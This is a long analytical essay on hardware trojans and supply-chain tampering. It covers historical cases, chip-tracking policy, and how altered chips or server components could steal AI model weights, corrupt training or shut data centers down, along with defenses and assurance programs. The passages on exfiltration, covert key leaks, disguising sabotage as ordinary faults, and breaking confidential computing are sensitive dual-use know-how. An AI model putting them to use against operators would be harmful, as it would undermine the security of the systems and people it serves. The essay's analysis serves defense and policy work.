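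Like a hardware Trojan, the pagers had a trigger (a message) and a payload (the explosive), but nobody has reported a change to their chips. As with Crypto AG, the attacker became the vendor. This solved the problem of getting tampered mass-produced parts to a chosen target, because Hezbollah placed the order itself.

### The hidden access in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA designed by Actel, a US company that Microsemi bought in 2010. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* that the chip had a hidden access function protected by a secret key. They extracted the key by measuring signals the chip gives off while it works. Someone with the key could disable the chip's security, read the customer's design, or permanently damage the chip. The function is part of the silicon, so no patch can remove it.

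An early draft became public on May 28, 2012, when someone posted a link to it on Reddit. Blogs soon claimed that Chinese manufacturers were putting backdoors in American military chips. The security expert Bruce Schneier was more careful, and headlined his piece *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012).

The claim about China was false. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov insists that he and Woods never blamed the Chinese, but a letter they had sent to government officials made it easy to think they had. In it they described an American military chip "manufactured in China" with a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer", mentioned weapons and nuclear power plants, and asked for more funding. Woods also worked for Quo Vadis Labs, which owned the measuring technique and wanted to sell it. This is a reason to be careful with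 the word "backdoor", though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

Microsemi replied on May 31 that it had not designed any feature to bypass its customers' security. It said it used the function to test chips at the factory and disabled it before shipping, and that customers could choose a setting that blocked access completely. According to Skorobogatov, Microsemi later reviewed the findings with the researchers and confirmed that they had found the factory test interface.

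The two sides eventually agreed on what the circuit was for and disagreed mostly about what to call it. The ProASIC3 had a backdoor if the term means any hidden way in, but there is no public evidence that anyone put it there to spy or used it in an attack. For the owner of a locked chip, the designer's intentions matter less than the fact that two researchers could find the key. Skorobogatov claims that the same technique recovers the chip's separate encryption key in 0.01 seconds, with parts costing less than $100.

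### Bloomberg's reports on Super Micro

In the most famous case of alleged hardware tampering, no one has publicly produced an altered board. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny chips to server motherboards made for Super Micro, a US company whose subcontractors assembled the boards in China. The report said that almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon, and that the chips could interfere with the small management processor on the board, contact the attackers' computers and fetch further instructions.

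Bloomberg cited 17 sources, nearly all anonymous. Apple, Amazon and Super Micro denied the story in unusual detail, and the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware security expert named in the article, said afterward that it closely matched attacks he had described to the reporters as theoretical possibilities. In December 2018, Super Micro announced that an outside investigations firm had tested a sample of its current and older motherboards and found no malicious hardware.

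Bloomberg stood by its story and published a second one in February 2021, citing more than 50 people. Bloomberg claimed that the US government had been investigating Super Micro products since about 2010 and had kept this secret to learn more. Some of the new allegations concerned altered firmware and a malicious update, not added chips. Super Micro called the article a mishmash of inaccurate allegations.

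The attack is possible in principle. In 2019, the security researcher Monta Elkins soldered a small chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall and used it to take control of the device, with equipment costing about $200. But the scale of Bloomberg's claim makes it doubtful. If dozens of companies had received altered motherboards, some should still have been in storage or on the second-hand market after 2018, when hardware security researchers had a reason to look for them. Nobody has publicly produced one in eight years. This doesn't rule out a smaller operation, or the firmware attacks in the second article, which leave less physical evidence.

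### The Syrian radar story

In September 2007, Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in eastern Syria, and Syrian air defenses did not stop them. Some people wondered whether Syria's radar contained chips with a hidden "kill switch" that Israel had activated. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, repeated the speculation in May 2008. It also quoted an anonymous US defense contractor, who said that a European chipmaker built processors with a remote kill switch.

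No one has produced a chip, a document or a named witness to support the kill switch claim. Aviation Week had already offered simpler explanations in 2007, reporting that Israel bombed and jammed a radar site near the Turkish border and might have attacked the air defense network electronically. Israel officially acknowledged the raid in 2018 but did not mention a kill switch. The story is mainly useful as an example of what a trojan could do and should not be counted as a case of tampering.

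### Rare, or rarely found?

The table lists each case and the production step at which the tampering happened, or would have happened if the allegation is true.

| Case | Step | Best public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Design, by the vendor | CIA history and Swiss inquiry | Confirmed |
| Network equipment | Delivery | Leaked NSA article with photographs | Well documented |
| Pagers and radios | Assembly, through front companies | Exploded devices and Israel's admission | Confirmed |
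| ProASIC3 | Design, by the vendor | Published tests and vendor's confirmation | Access real, malice unproven |
| Super Micro | Board assembly and firmware | Mostly anonymous sources | Unconfirmed |
| Syrian radar | Chip design or manufacture | Anonymous speculation | Unconfirmed |

The table may show that attackers seldom tamper with chips because they have easier options. The NSA could reach Syria's backbone by opening a package of equipment in transit, whereas a trojan added at a foundry would also have gone to every other customer. Israel's pager operation relied on a company name and rigged batteries. Hackers who have broken into chip companies appear to have been satisfied with copying the designs.

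The other reading is that tampering is common but rarely becomes public. The CIA owned Crypto AG for 48 years, and the proof came out two years after the company closed. No customer exposed any of the three confirmed cases by inspecting the product. Leaked documents revealed two of them, and the third was revealed when the attacker set off the payload. Companies and governments that find tampering have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement would embarrass them and warn the attacker.

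The absence of public cases proves little when exposure is unlikely. If each secret operation had a 1% chance of becoming public, there would be a 37% chance that 100 operations all stayed secret. If the chance of exposure were 10%, the chance that 30 operations all stayed secret would be about 4%. Nobody knows the actual chance of exposure, but it is probably lower for a trojan in silicon than for a tampered pager.

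There is also some evidence of tampering closer to the chip. In September 2013, the New York Times reported on leaked NSA documents about a program to weaken commercial encryption. The agency had reportedly found ways into some encryption chips, either by working with chipmakers to insert backdoors or by exploiting existing flaws. The documents did not identify the chips, and the report does not establish whether anyone altered a design. The Times also reported that a US manufacturer agreed to add a backdoor to computer hardware that a foreign target had ordered.

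Both readings are probably right about different steps. Secret cooperation between a vendor and its own government is consistent with the record and easy to hide, so there may be many more cases like Crypto AG. Secret changes made at a foundry against the designer's wishes are harder to carry out and offer little that other methods don't, so the lack of known cases is less surprising. All three confirmed operations were the work of the United States and its allies, whose secrets have come out through leaks, journalism and occasional boasts. The public record contains much less about what Chinese or Russian agencies have done.

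### China's questions about the H20

If vendors and their governments are the most likely source of tampering, China has reason to worry about American AI chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a data-center GPU designed to stay within US export limits. The US government had blocked H20 sales in April and had just agreed to let them resume.

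Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which refers to "serious security issues" in NVIDIA's chips. The regulator was concerned because US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and US experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told NVIDIA to explain the risks and hand over documents.

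An NVIDIA spokesperson denied that the company's chips have backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control" them (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*). A few days later, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a blog post that the company's GPUs have no kill switches and should not have them.

The regulator does not appear to have published any technical evidence, such as a suspicious circuit or a recorded signal. Its two arguments are about what US politicians wanted and what NVIDIA could build, not what was in the H20. China also had another reason to discourage sales, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Still, the only public assurance that the allegation is false comes from NVIDIA, and Crypto AG also gave its customers assurances that proved false.

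Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of servers with AI chips to find out whether the chips were being diverted to China. Some trackers were in the packaging and others inside the servers. As with the NSA's routers, the authorities would have added the trackers during delivery, without altering the chips.

### Proposals for location checks

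The regulator's worry about US lawmakers had a clear basis. In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters he wanted AI chips to report their location and to be unable to start without an export license. Later that month, members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which focuses on location reporting.

The proposal is a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

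The most technical kind of location check is based on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the time t that this takes. If signals travel at speed v, the chip's distance d from the server cannot be more than

d = v × t / 2

Light in optical fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away. It therefore can't be in China, since Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is more than 1,800 kilometers from Singapore. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer. A slow reply could come from a smuggled chip or a congested network. Someone who extracted the chip's key, however, could answer from a computer in Singapore while the chip was in Shenzhen.

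The Chip Security Act would allow other methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of the bill becoming law. The mechanism must be able to show whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. It could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would count. Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for regular audits by moving the evidence. The warehouse full of replica servers in the 2026 Super Micro prosecution supports this objection.

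Industry disagreed about whether signal-based tracking was practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Foster's summary of the private reaction from NVIDIA's representatives: "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

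NVIDIA had changed its public position by November 30, when it announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool, introduced in 2025, verifies the identity and location of NVIDIA's products for US export audits, and it already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. The company was under heavy political pressure at the time. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), NVIDIA's board was still investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted the chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang later denied to Congress that he had shared sensitive information.

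On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defense act for fiscal year 2027. The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, say the measure would require businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling. They quote a former White House official who expects the act to ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months. The House had not yet voted on the text that day.

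### Can a built-in control be abused like a trojan?

In his post, Reber argues against remote controls in chips. Like a trojan, a kill switch has a trigger (a secret command) and a payload (a shutdown). The manufacturer installs it openly and for a lawful purpose, but the circuit can't identify who is sending the command. An attacker who steals the key, or finds a flaw in how the chip checks it, gets the effect of a trojan in every chip sold without tampering with any of them.

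Three past cases give this argument some support. In 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders tapped more than 100 mobile phones in Greece, including the prime minister's, by secretly switching on a wiretapping function that Ericsson had built into its telephone exchanges for the police. Reber's own example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 US proposal for an encryption chip whose keys the government would hold. The cryptographer Matt Blaze showed in 1994 that users could get around the government's access, so a built-in control can also fail the people it is supposed to serve. The ProASIC3 is a third example, because measurements could reveal the key that protected its test interface.

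Supporters of location checks reply that these are not kill switches. A chip that only signs a random number accepts no commands, so an attacker who stole its key could lie about the chip's location but could not shut it down or change its results. Unlike a trojan, the function can also be public, so that buyers know what it does and outside experts can look for flaws. Some supporters compare it to the feature that finds a lost phone. Reber rejects the comparison because the phone's owner controls that feature and can turn it off. However, an export control that the owner could turn off would do little to stop smugglers.

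Blocking unlicensed chips from starting, as Foster suggested, is harder to defend. One version would give each chip a license that expires unless the manufacturer renews it, so the chip would not need to accept shutdown commands. But anyone who interrupted the renewals for long enough could disable every chip that depended on them, including honest customers' chips. Requiring several organizations to approve each decision would make a single stolen key less dangerous, but it would not reassure a buyer in China if all the organizations were American.

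NVIDIA's argument against new controls is incomplete, because the company already signs the firmware that its GPUs accept. Even if the silicon contains no kill switch today, a future update could probably slow or disable a chip if the owner installed it. A location check would therefore add less risk than its opponents suggest, at least for owners who install NVIDIA's updates anyway. It would add more risk for owners who refuse updates, because they could not decline a check built into the silicon or easily confirm that it did nothing beyond its published description.

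## What a compromised chip could do in an AI data center

An attacker who gets an altered chip into a data center still has to make it do something useful. A typical AI server holds eight GPUs and one or two central processors (CPUs), and network cards connect it to thousands of similar servers. Scheduling software decides which servers run which job and moves the work when a machine fails. An altered GPU therefore processes only a small piece of a job that the attacker did not choose. It also has no internet connection of its own.

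The obstacles depend on whether the attacker wants to steal a model's weights, corrupt its training or answers, or shut the machines down.

### Stealing model weights

A trojan inside an accelerator can easily read a model's weights, because the chip needs them unencrypted to calculate with them. Encrypting the weights on disk and on the way to the chip doesn't prevent this.

One chip rarely holds a whole frontier model. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the US research institute RAND (2024) put the size of such models in the terabytes. If eight chips share a one-terabyte model equally, a trojan in one of them has direct access to about 125 gigabytes. To get the whole model, the attacker needs altered chips in all eight positions, a trojan that can read neighboring chips' memory, or enough time for the scheduler to assign every piece of the model to the altered chip.

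The trojan then has to get the data out. It can only pass data to the server's software or network card, so the attacker probably needs malicious software there to forward it. Someone who can install that software may be able to copy the weights without a trojan.

The amount of data is also a problem for the thief. Sending one terabyte takes about 12 days at a megabyte per second and 32 years at a kilobyte per second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, proposes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the part of the network with the weights, so that theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave for legitimate reasons. Some of the experts RAND interviewed considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would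 be ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work.

An attacker who is also a customer could try to collect the weights through the model's answers. If a trojan influenced the choice of words so that each token carried one hidden bit, a reply of 1,000 tokens would carry 125 bytes. The attacker would need eight billion such replies to collect one terabyte.

Small secrets are much easier to steal. A 256-bit encryption key would fit in a single reply. A trojan like Perez and Pagliarini's, which leaks a key through the power supply, could send it in about four minutes even at one bit per second. RAND notes that many experts consider such leaks too slow for stealing weights directly, but that a thief could use them to get a key that decrypts the weights. The thief would still need a copy of the encrypted weights.

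A limit on outgoing data also does little to protect the ideas behind a model. A later RAND report warns that those ideas can leak through conversations or visible screens.

### Attacks on the memory connection

AI companies hope to protect model weights in use with confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a program's memory and keeps the key inside the chip. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read the program's data. The processor also signs a statement that the protection is on, so customers can check this before sending anything secret. In 2024, the experts RAND consulted overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step but not yet ready for production.

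In October 2025, researchers showed that someone who can open a server may be able to defeat this protection cheaply. One team, led from KU Leuven in Belgium, built a device for about $50 that sits between a processor and its memory. Their attack, Battering RAM, broke the protections of Intel and AMD server processors that use DDR4 memory. Another team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, attacked newer machines with DDR5 memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, recovered the secret keys that processors use to sign their statements.

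With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's confidential computing, although the attack did not break into the GPU. A customer could receive a valid-looking statement and send a model to the machine, whose owner could then read everything. Thiergart and colleagues note that even NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a protected CPU to isolate their memory. They add that commercial products do not aim to resist physical attacks, and Intel and AMD said the same in response to the findings.

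Confidential computing can still stop a hacker who has only network access, but it offers less protection against a technician, a server maker or anyone who can open the machine on its way to the customer.

Smith and Ingram describe an older physical attack, Hermes, which recovered entire neural networks from the unencrypted traffic between a CPU and a GPU. Recent data-center GPUs can encrypt that traffic. None of these attacks requires a foundry or an altered chip, so a thief with access to the server has little reason to use a trojan.

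### What faulty chips do to training

Chips sometimes produce wrong results without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The usual cause is a manufacturing defect that shows up only at certain temperatures, under certain workloads, or after some wear. These failures are the best available guide to what a sabotaged chip might do, because researchers can study real cases.

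Meta reported six interruptions from silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, or one every nine days. These made up 1.4% of all unexpected interruptions. Google estimated that such an event happened every week or two while it trained Gemini. Both figures date from 2024, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) still relies on them, and AI companies do not seem to have published many newer ones. At Meta's rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have such an interruption about every day and a half. The true rate of corruption is probably higher, because Meta could count only the cases it noticed.

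In each step of training an AI model, groups of chips process different pieces of data. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of changes to the weights that would reduce the model's errors. The cluster averages the gradients and updates the weights. Engineers watch the loss, which measures how large the model's errors are.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests. They trained the same model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using software that keeps calculations in the same order on every run. With this software, healthy servers gave identical results, so any difference came from a fault.

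Error rates varied greatly between servers. On the worst one, an average of 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. Others made less than one error per billion values, and three made none in that test. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods without any. In any single step, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the weights slowly drifted away from those on the healthy server, but the loss looked almost the same, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the drift. One server worked perfectly for 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

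The drift usually did little harm. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing language model on the faulty servers, and its accuracy was mostly similar to that of a model from the healthy server. The two models' answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. On one server, however, the loss jumped near the end of training on a reading comprehension task, and the resulting model answered none of the test questions correctly, compared with 91% for the healthy server's model.

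Each experiment used a single server. In a large cluster, averaging would make most errors smaller. If 128 groups of chips contribute equally and one has a 5.1% error in its gradient, the error in the average is only about 0.04%. Averaging helps less against a single huge value. A number that an error has multiplied by 65,536 is still about 500 times too large after division by 128. However, many training programs limit the size of each update, so such an error may waste one step rather than ruin the model.

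Large errors are not always the most harmful. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some fade as training continues, while others push later updates in the wrong direction and cause lasting damage. A patient saboteur would prefer the second kind, but would have to predict which errors last in a model that may not exist when the chip is designed.

### Could sabotage pass for an ordinary fault?

A single sabotaged chip could easily pass for a defective one. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent GPU defects that cause errors only under some conditions, as a trojan with a rare trigger would. Operators have little reason to investigate further once they have removed a bad machine. The faulty servers in Ma and colleagues' study were repaired and returned to service without a laboratory opening their chips.

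Investigators might still notice an unnatural pattern of errors. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes three million hours of simulation that introduced faults into a detailed model of a data-center GPU. The results show how many bits tend to change at once and which neighboring calculations go wrong together. These statistics could help investigators identify errors that don't look like ordinary defects, although a careful attacker could imitate such defects.

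Routine checks would limit the damage even if no one suspected sabotage. The cloud company in Ma and colleagues' study tests each server after installation and again when a customer returns it. One test trains a small language model and compares the results with stored correct values. This testing can miss a fault that develops during a months-long training run, and it would miss a trojan whose trigger doesn't appear in the test.

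Checking during training is harder. Ma and colleagues tried adding checksums to the calculations, but this did not detect errors reliably. They suggest keeping a spare group of chips that repeats the work of a different group at each step. With 128 groups, this would have a 1 in 128 chance of catching an error in a single step, and about a 50% chance of catching a saboteur who corrupts 89 steps.

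*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation. The software repeats the latest training step when it detects a suspicious update. This worked well against simulated faults in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

These checks assume that faults are rare and differ from chip to chip, which is not true if a foundry has put the same trojan into every chip. If certain data triggers the trojan, spare chips processing that data will make the same mistake, and repeating the step will reproduce it. The stored reference values may also be wrong if they came from altered chips. The operator would have to compare results with those from another supplier's hardware, allowing for differences in rounding.

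Making a model worse is also much easier than teaching it a chosen behavior. To teach a behavior, a trojan would have to push the weights in the same direction over many steps, which requires knowing the model's structure and which part of the training job the altered chip handles. An attacker with that much inside knowledge could probably poison the training data instead. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) cites joint reporting that attackers already poison training data.

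Attacks on a finished model's answers, like those tested on small accelerators, also depend on which server the scheduler picks. If one in 1,000 servers has an altered chip and requests are spread evenly, each request has a 0.1% chance of reaching an altered server. An attacker who can repeat a request about 700 times has a 50% chance of reaching one at least once, but an attacker who wants to change the answer to someone else's question may get only one chance. If every server has the trojan, the scheduler's choice doesn't matter.

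### Shutting machines down

A trojan that only has to stop a chip can be simple, because it doesn't need any information about the model or a way to send data out. Stopping one chip can halt a training job that uses thousands.

Operators are used to interruptions, however. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training, or about one every three hours, and the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. The software regularly saves the model's state, so if an attacker stops one chip, engineers can replace the machine and continue from the last saved copy after only a short delay.

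Slow sabotage could go unnoticed among these failures for a while. If 1% of Meta's GPUs had each stopped once a month, interruptions would have risen by about 70%, but the extra ones would all have come from the same 160 or so chips. Meta's overall rate was one interruption per GPU in almost six years, so chips that failed every month would stand out, and operators would remove them.

Stopping most of a cluster at once would do far more harm, because no operator keeps thousands of spare GPUs, but it is hard to make the chips fail together. If each chip has a counter that starts when it receives power, chips that started on different days will stop on different days. A shared signal would solve this, but it has to reach every chip through the operator's network or software. An attacker who can send it may also be able to shut the machines down with ordinary malware.

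If the chips work again after a restart, the cluster may lose only hours. Permanent damage would be much worse, because replacements could take at least four months to make, and new chips from the same masks would contain the same trojan. Operators would notice such an attack immediately, so it would probably suit a government that wants to disable a rival's computers once, at the start of a conflict. The dispute over remote disabling shows that governments already worry about this.

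### Network cards, management controllers and power equipment

Other parts of a server are often better placed for an attack than the accelerator. A network card already sends data to other machines, and in many AI clusters it can read GPU memory without involving the CPU. This makes training faster, but an altered card could use the same access to read weights and then send them. The limits on data leaving the building would still apply. Encrypting data before it leaves the accelerator would stop the card from reading it, and Thiergart and colleagues want future accelerators to do this.

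The management controller is a small computer on the server's circuit board that works even when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart machines and install firmware remotely, so whoever controls it can do the same. In 2021, the Iranian security company Amnpardaz reported malware called iLOBleed in the management controllers of HPE servers. It repeatedly erased the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while making them appear to succeed.

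An attacker doesn't have to alter the controller if its software has a flaw. In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC software, which many server makers use, to take control without a password. Someone who wants to shut down a cluster would find it far easier to exploit the same flaw in thousands of controllers than to plant thousands of trojans. Operators can reduce the risk by keeping the controllers on a separate network.

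An attacker can shut down a data center through its power and cooling equipment, without tampering with any computers. In 2022, the security company Armis found flaws in APC backup power supplies that let an attacker control them over the internet, and its researchers made one device smoke. In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The report did not establish that anyone had used them for sabotage. Backup generators and spare cooling units help when one unit breaks, but less so when every unit has the same flaw.

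AI training also puts unusual strain on power equipment. Meta reported that when its GPUs all paused or resumed together, the data center's power demand could change by tens of megawatts. Someone who controlled the scheduling software might cause such swings deliberately, without any altered hardware.

Attackers can also get into the network through building systems. RAND's examples include the theft of data on 110 million Target customers, which involved the retailer's heating and air-conditioning supplier.

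### How RAND ranks supply-chain attacks

RAND's 2024 study is the best-known attempt to rank the ways of stealing weights. It lists 38 kinds of attack and scores each for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with $1,000 to a top-priority government operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Scores run from 1, for little chance of success, to 5, for a high chance. The table shows RAND's scores for some of the attacks most relevant to hardware, with bribery and social engineering (tricking employees) for comparison.

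| Attack | Amateur | Professional hacker | Crime group or insider | Major state | Top state priority |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Services and equipment from suppliers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct physical access | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Breaking a device's physical protection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Leaks through power, sound or radio signals | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bribery and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
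| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The high scores in the first row are for all "services and equipment", which covers everything from GPUs to printers, chat software and the wiring in the walls. RAND does not score chips separately, so these scores are not evidence that trojans in GPUs are likely. RAND's cases include Crypto AG, SolarWinds and flaws in Gigabyte's firmware, but no confirmed trojan added at a foundry. A score for foundry trojans alone would probably be much lower, at least for criminals.

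The scores are rough averages of expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, and revised its draft scores based on their comments. Most of them commented on only a minority of the attacks. RAND also looked for real cases of each attack and rejected opinions that the cases contradicted. It could still include an attack with no public case if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several said they knew of secret cases.

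RAND reports that the experts disagreed widely about supply-chain attacks and the most capable attackers. The scores are also based on an average technology company with basic defenses, so they may be too high for a well-protected AI company. But RAND warns that known cases understate what governments can do. The study covers only theft, so it does not rank sabotage.

RAND also defines five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker. At Level 4, the organization no longer trusts general-purpose hardware with its most important protections and uses confidential computing. Level 5 allows hardware only from the organization itself or an extremely reliable source, and requires mathematical proof that key components are designed correctly. RAND concluded in 2024 that no one could yet achieve Level 5. Some of its experts thought Level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while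 others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable governments.

### Work on the highest level

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues tries to turn SL5 into detailed requirements. It comes from a task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The task force starts with measures that take years, such as new buildings and changes to chips. Unlike RAND's study, the standard also aims to protect models from sabotage.

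Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can change a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms". Their requirements for preventing this are fairly general. Chipmakers should protect chips against tampering during design and manufacturing. Buyers should inspect important parts before use and test a sample of accelerators to confirm that the security features work, for example that a chip rejects unsigned firmware. A trojan with a rare trigger could pass all of these tests.

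The draft is much stricter about the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. It requires two of them in series, from different suppliers, so that one compromised device does not expose the data. AI companies can't easily do the same with accelerators, because a model needs its weights in readable form on whichever chip runs it. A second supplier's chip could check the results, but it could not stop the first from leaking the weights. The draft recommends several suppliers only where the market allows it.

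IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national program to reach SL5. The proposal lists hardware security among the main needs, along with software, staff and buildings.

### The guidance from the NSA and its partners

The official guidance on AI supply chains gives hardware much less attention. The Australian Cyber Security Centre published it in October 2025 and updated it on March 5, 2026. The NSA and agencies from six other countries endorsed it, and the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists it under March 13.

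The agencies write that most risks to AI hardware "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems". They say accelerators add risks through their drivers and firmware, but do not discuss trojans in silicon. They recommend signed drivers and firmware, checks when a machine starts, activity logs, and separate networks for managing equipment. These measures would help against attacks on management controllers and altered firmware, but not against a trojan inserted at the foundry.

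The guidance does not rank the risks. It includes case studies of leaked data, poisoned training data, malicious models and compromised AI software, but none of tampered hardware. For hardware, it advises following existing security practices, which is reasonable for most organizations because few of them could inspect a GPU for a trojan.

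## Assurance programs and procurement rules

US rules on hardware security developed around military chips, which the Defense Department orders in small numbers and keeps in service for decades. The department has tried either buying only from companies it has vetted or checking the design, production steps and finished chip regardless of who made them, but neither approach covers most AI accelerators.

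### Trusted suppliers

In February 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the U.S. Department of Defense, warned in *High Performance Microchip Supply* that advanced chip factories were moving abroad and that the military could lose its source of trustworthy chips. The board did not think testing or reverse engineering could reliably reveal a malicious change in a finished chip, so a buyer would have to start with a trusted factory.

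The Defense Department hired IBM in 2004 to make sensitive chips in the United States under a program called Trusted Foundry. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, later accredited other companies, including designers, packaging firms and test laboratories. Accredited companies must follow rules on their staff, buildings and computer systems. According to Rambus, which sells security circuits to chip designers, defense programs must still use accredited suppliers for custom chips unless they request a waiver.

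The Trusted Foundry program needed a company that made leading-edge chips and would work under government rules. IBM left chip manufacturing in 2015 and handed its factories to GlobalFoundries, which the government of Abu Dhabi owned at the time. In 2018, GlobalFoundries stopped developing 7-nanometer technology and concentrated on older processes. ORF America's *The U.S. Defense Industry Still Faces a Chip Challenge* identifies a GlobalFoundries factory as the most advanced trusted foundry that makes chips for the military at scale. The company's most advanced process is 12-nanometer, several generations behind those used for current AI accelerators.

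The main obstacle is money. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* notes that leading-edge factories have become so expensive that even governments must outsource production. The Pentagon's orders could not keep such a factory busy, since its share of chip consumption was less than 1% according to the National Defense Industrial Association's *Trusted Microelectronics Joint Working Group* (2017). Fortune (2024) reports that companies in the trusted program often struggle to meet the Pentagon's requirements or to earn a return on its orders. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) says the program has also limited the Pentagon's choice of partners.

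Accreditation also does more to keep a chip design secret than to keep it free of trojans. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) describes Trusted Foundry as a layer on top of GlobalFoundries' commercial production that prevents unauthorized disclosure of classified information. Secrecy makes a design harder to tamper with, but vetting can miss a dishonest employee, and an accredited factory will still manufacture a trojan that came in with licensed IP.

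Twenty years after the board's warning, *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2025) still found gaps between the intent of the department's trusted-chip policies and what happened in practice.

### Levels of assurance

The alternative is to let commercial companies do much of the work and look for evidence that nobody has tampered with the result. The defense act for fiscal year 2019 required hardware assurance standards, according to slides from the National Cryptologic Foundation. The NSA responded with three levels of assurance, based on how much harm a failure would cause.

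| Level | If the system fails | If an attacker subverts it | Essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningful loss of US capability | Harm | Remain available |
| 2 | Grave consequences | Serious harm | May be degraded, but backups exist |
| 3 | Extremely grave consequences | Exceptionally grave harm | Interrupted |

A program first chooses a level for the whole system, such as an aircraft, and then one for each important component. In a Level 3 aircraft, a chip stays at Level 3 if its failure would end the mission, drops to Level 2 if the failure would have only a partial effect, and drops to Level 1 if the effect would be negligible.

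NSA limits these reductions because a simple part can still do great damage. It gives the example of a component that manages power distribution, which may be neither complex nor sensitive but could cause a catastrophe if an attacker controlled it. No networked component should have a lower assurance level than any component it connects to without filtering. In an AI cluster, where thousands of accelerators exchange data directly, this rule would raise nearly all of them to the level of the most critical one.

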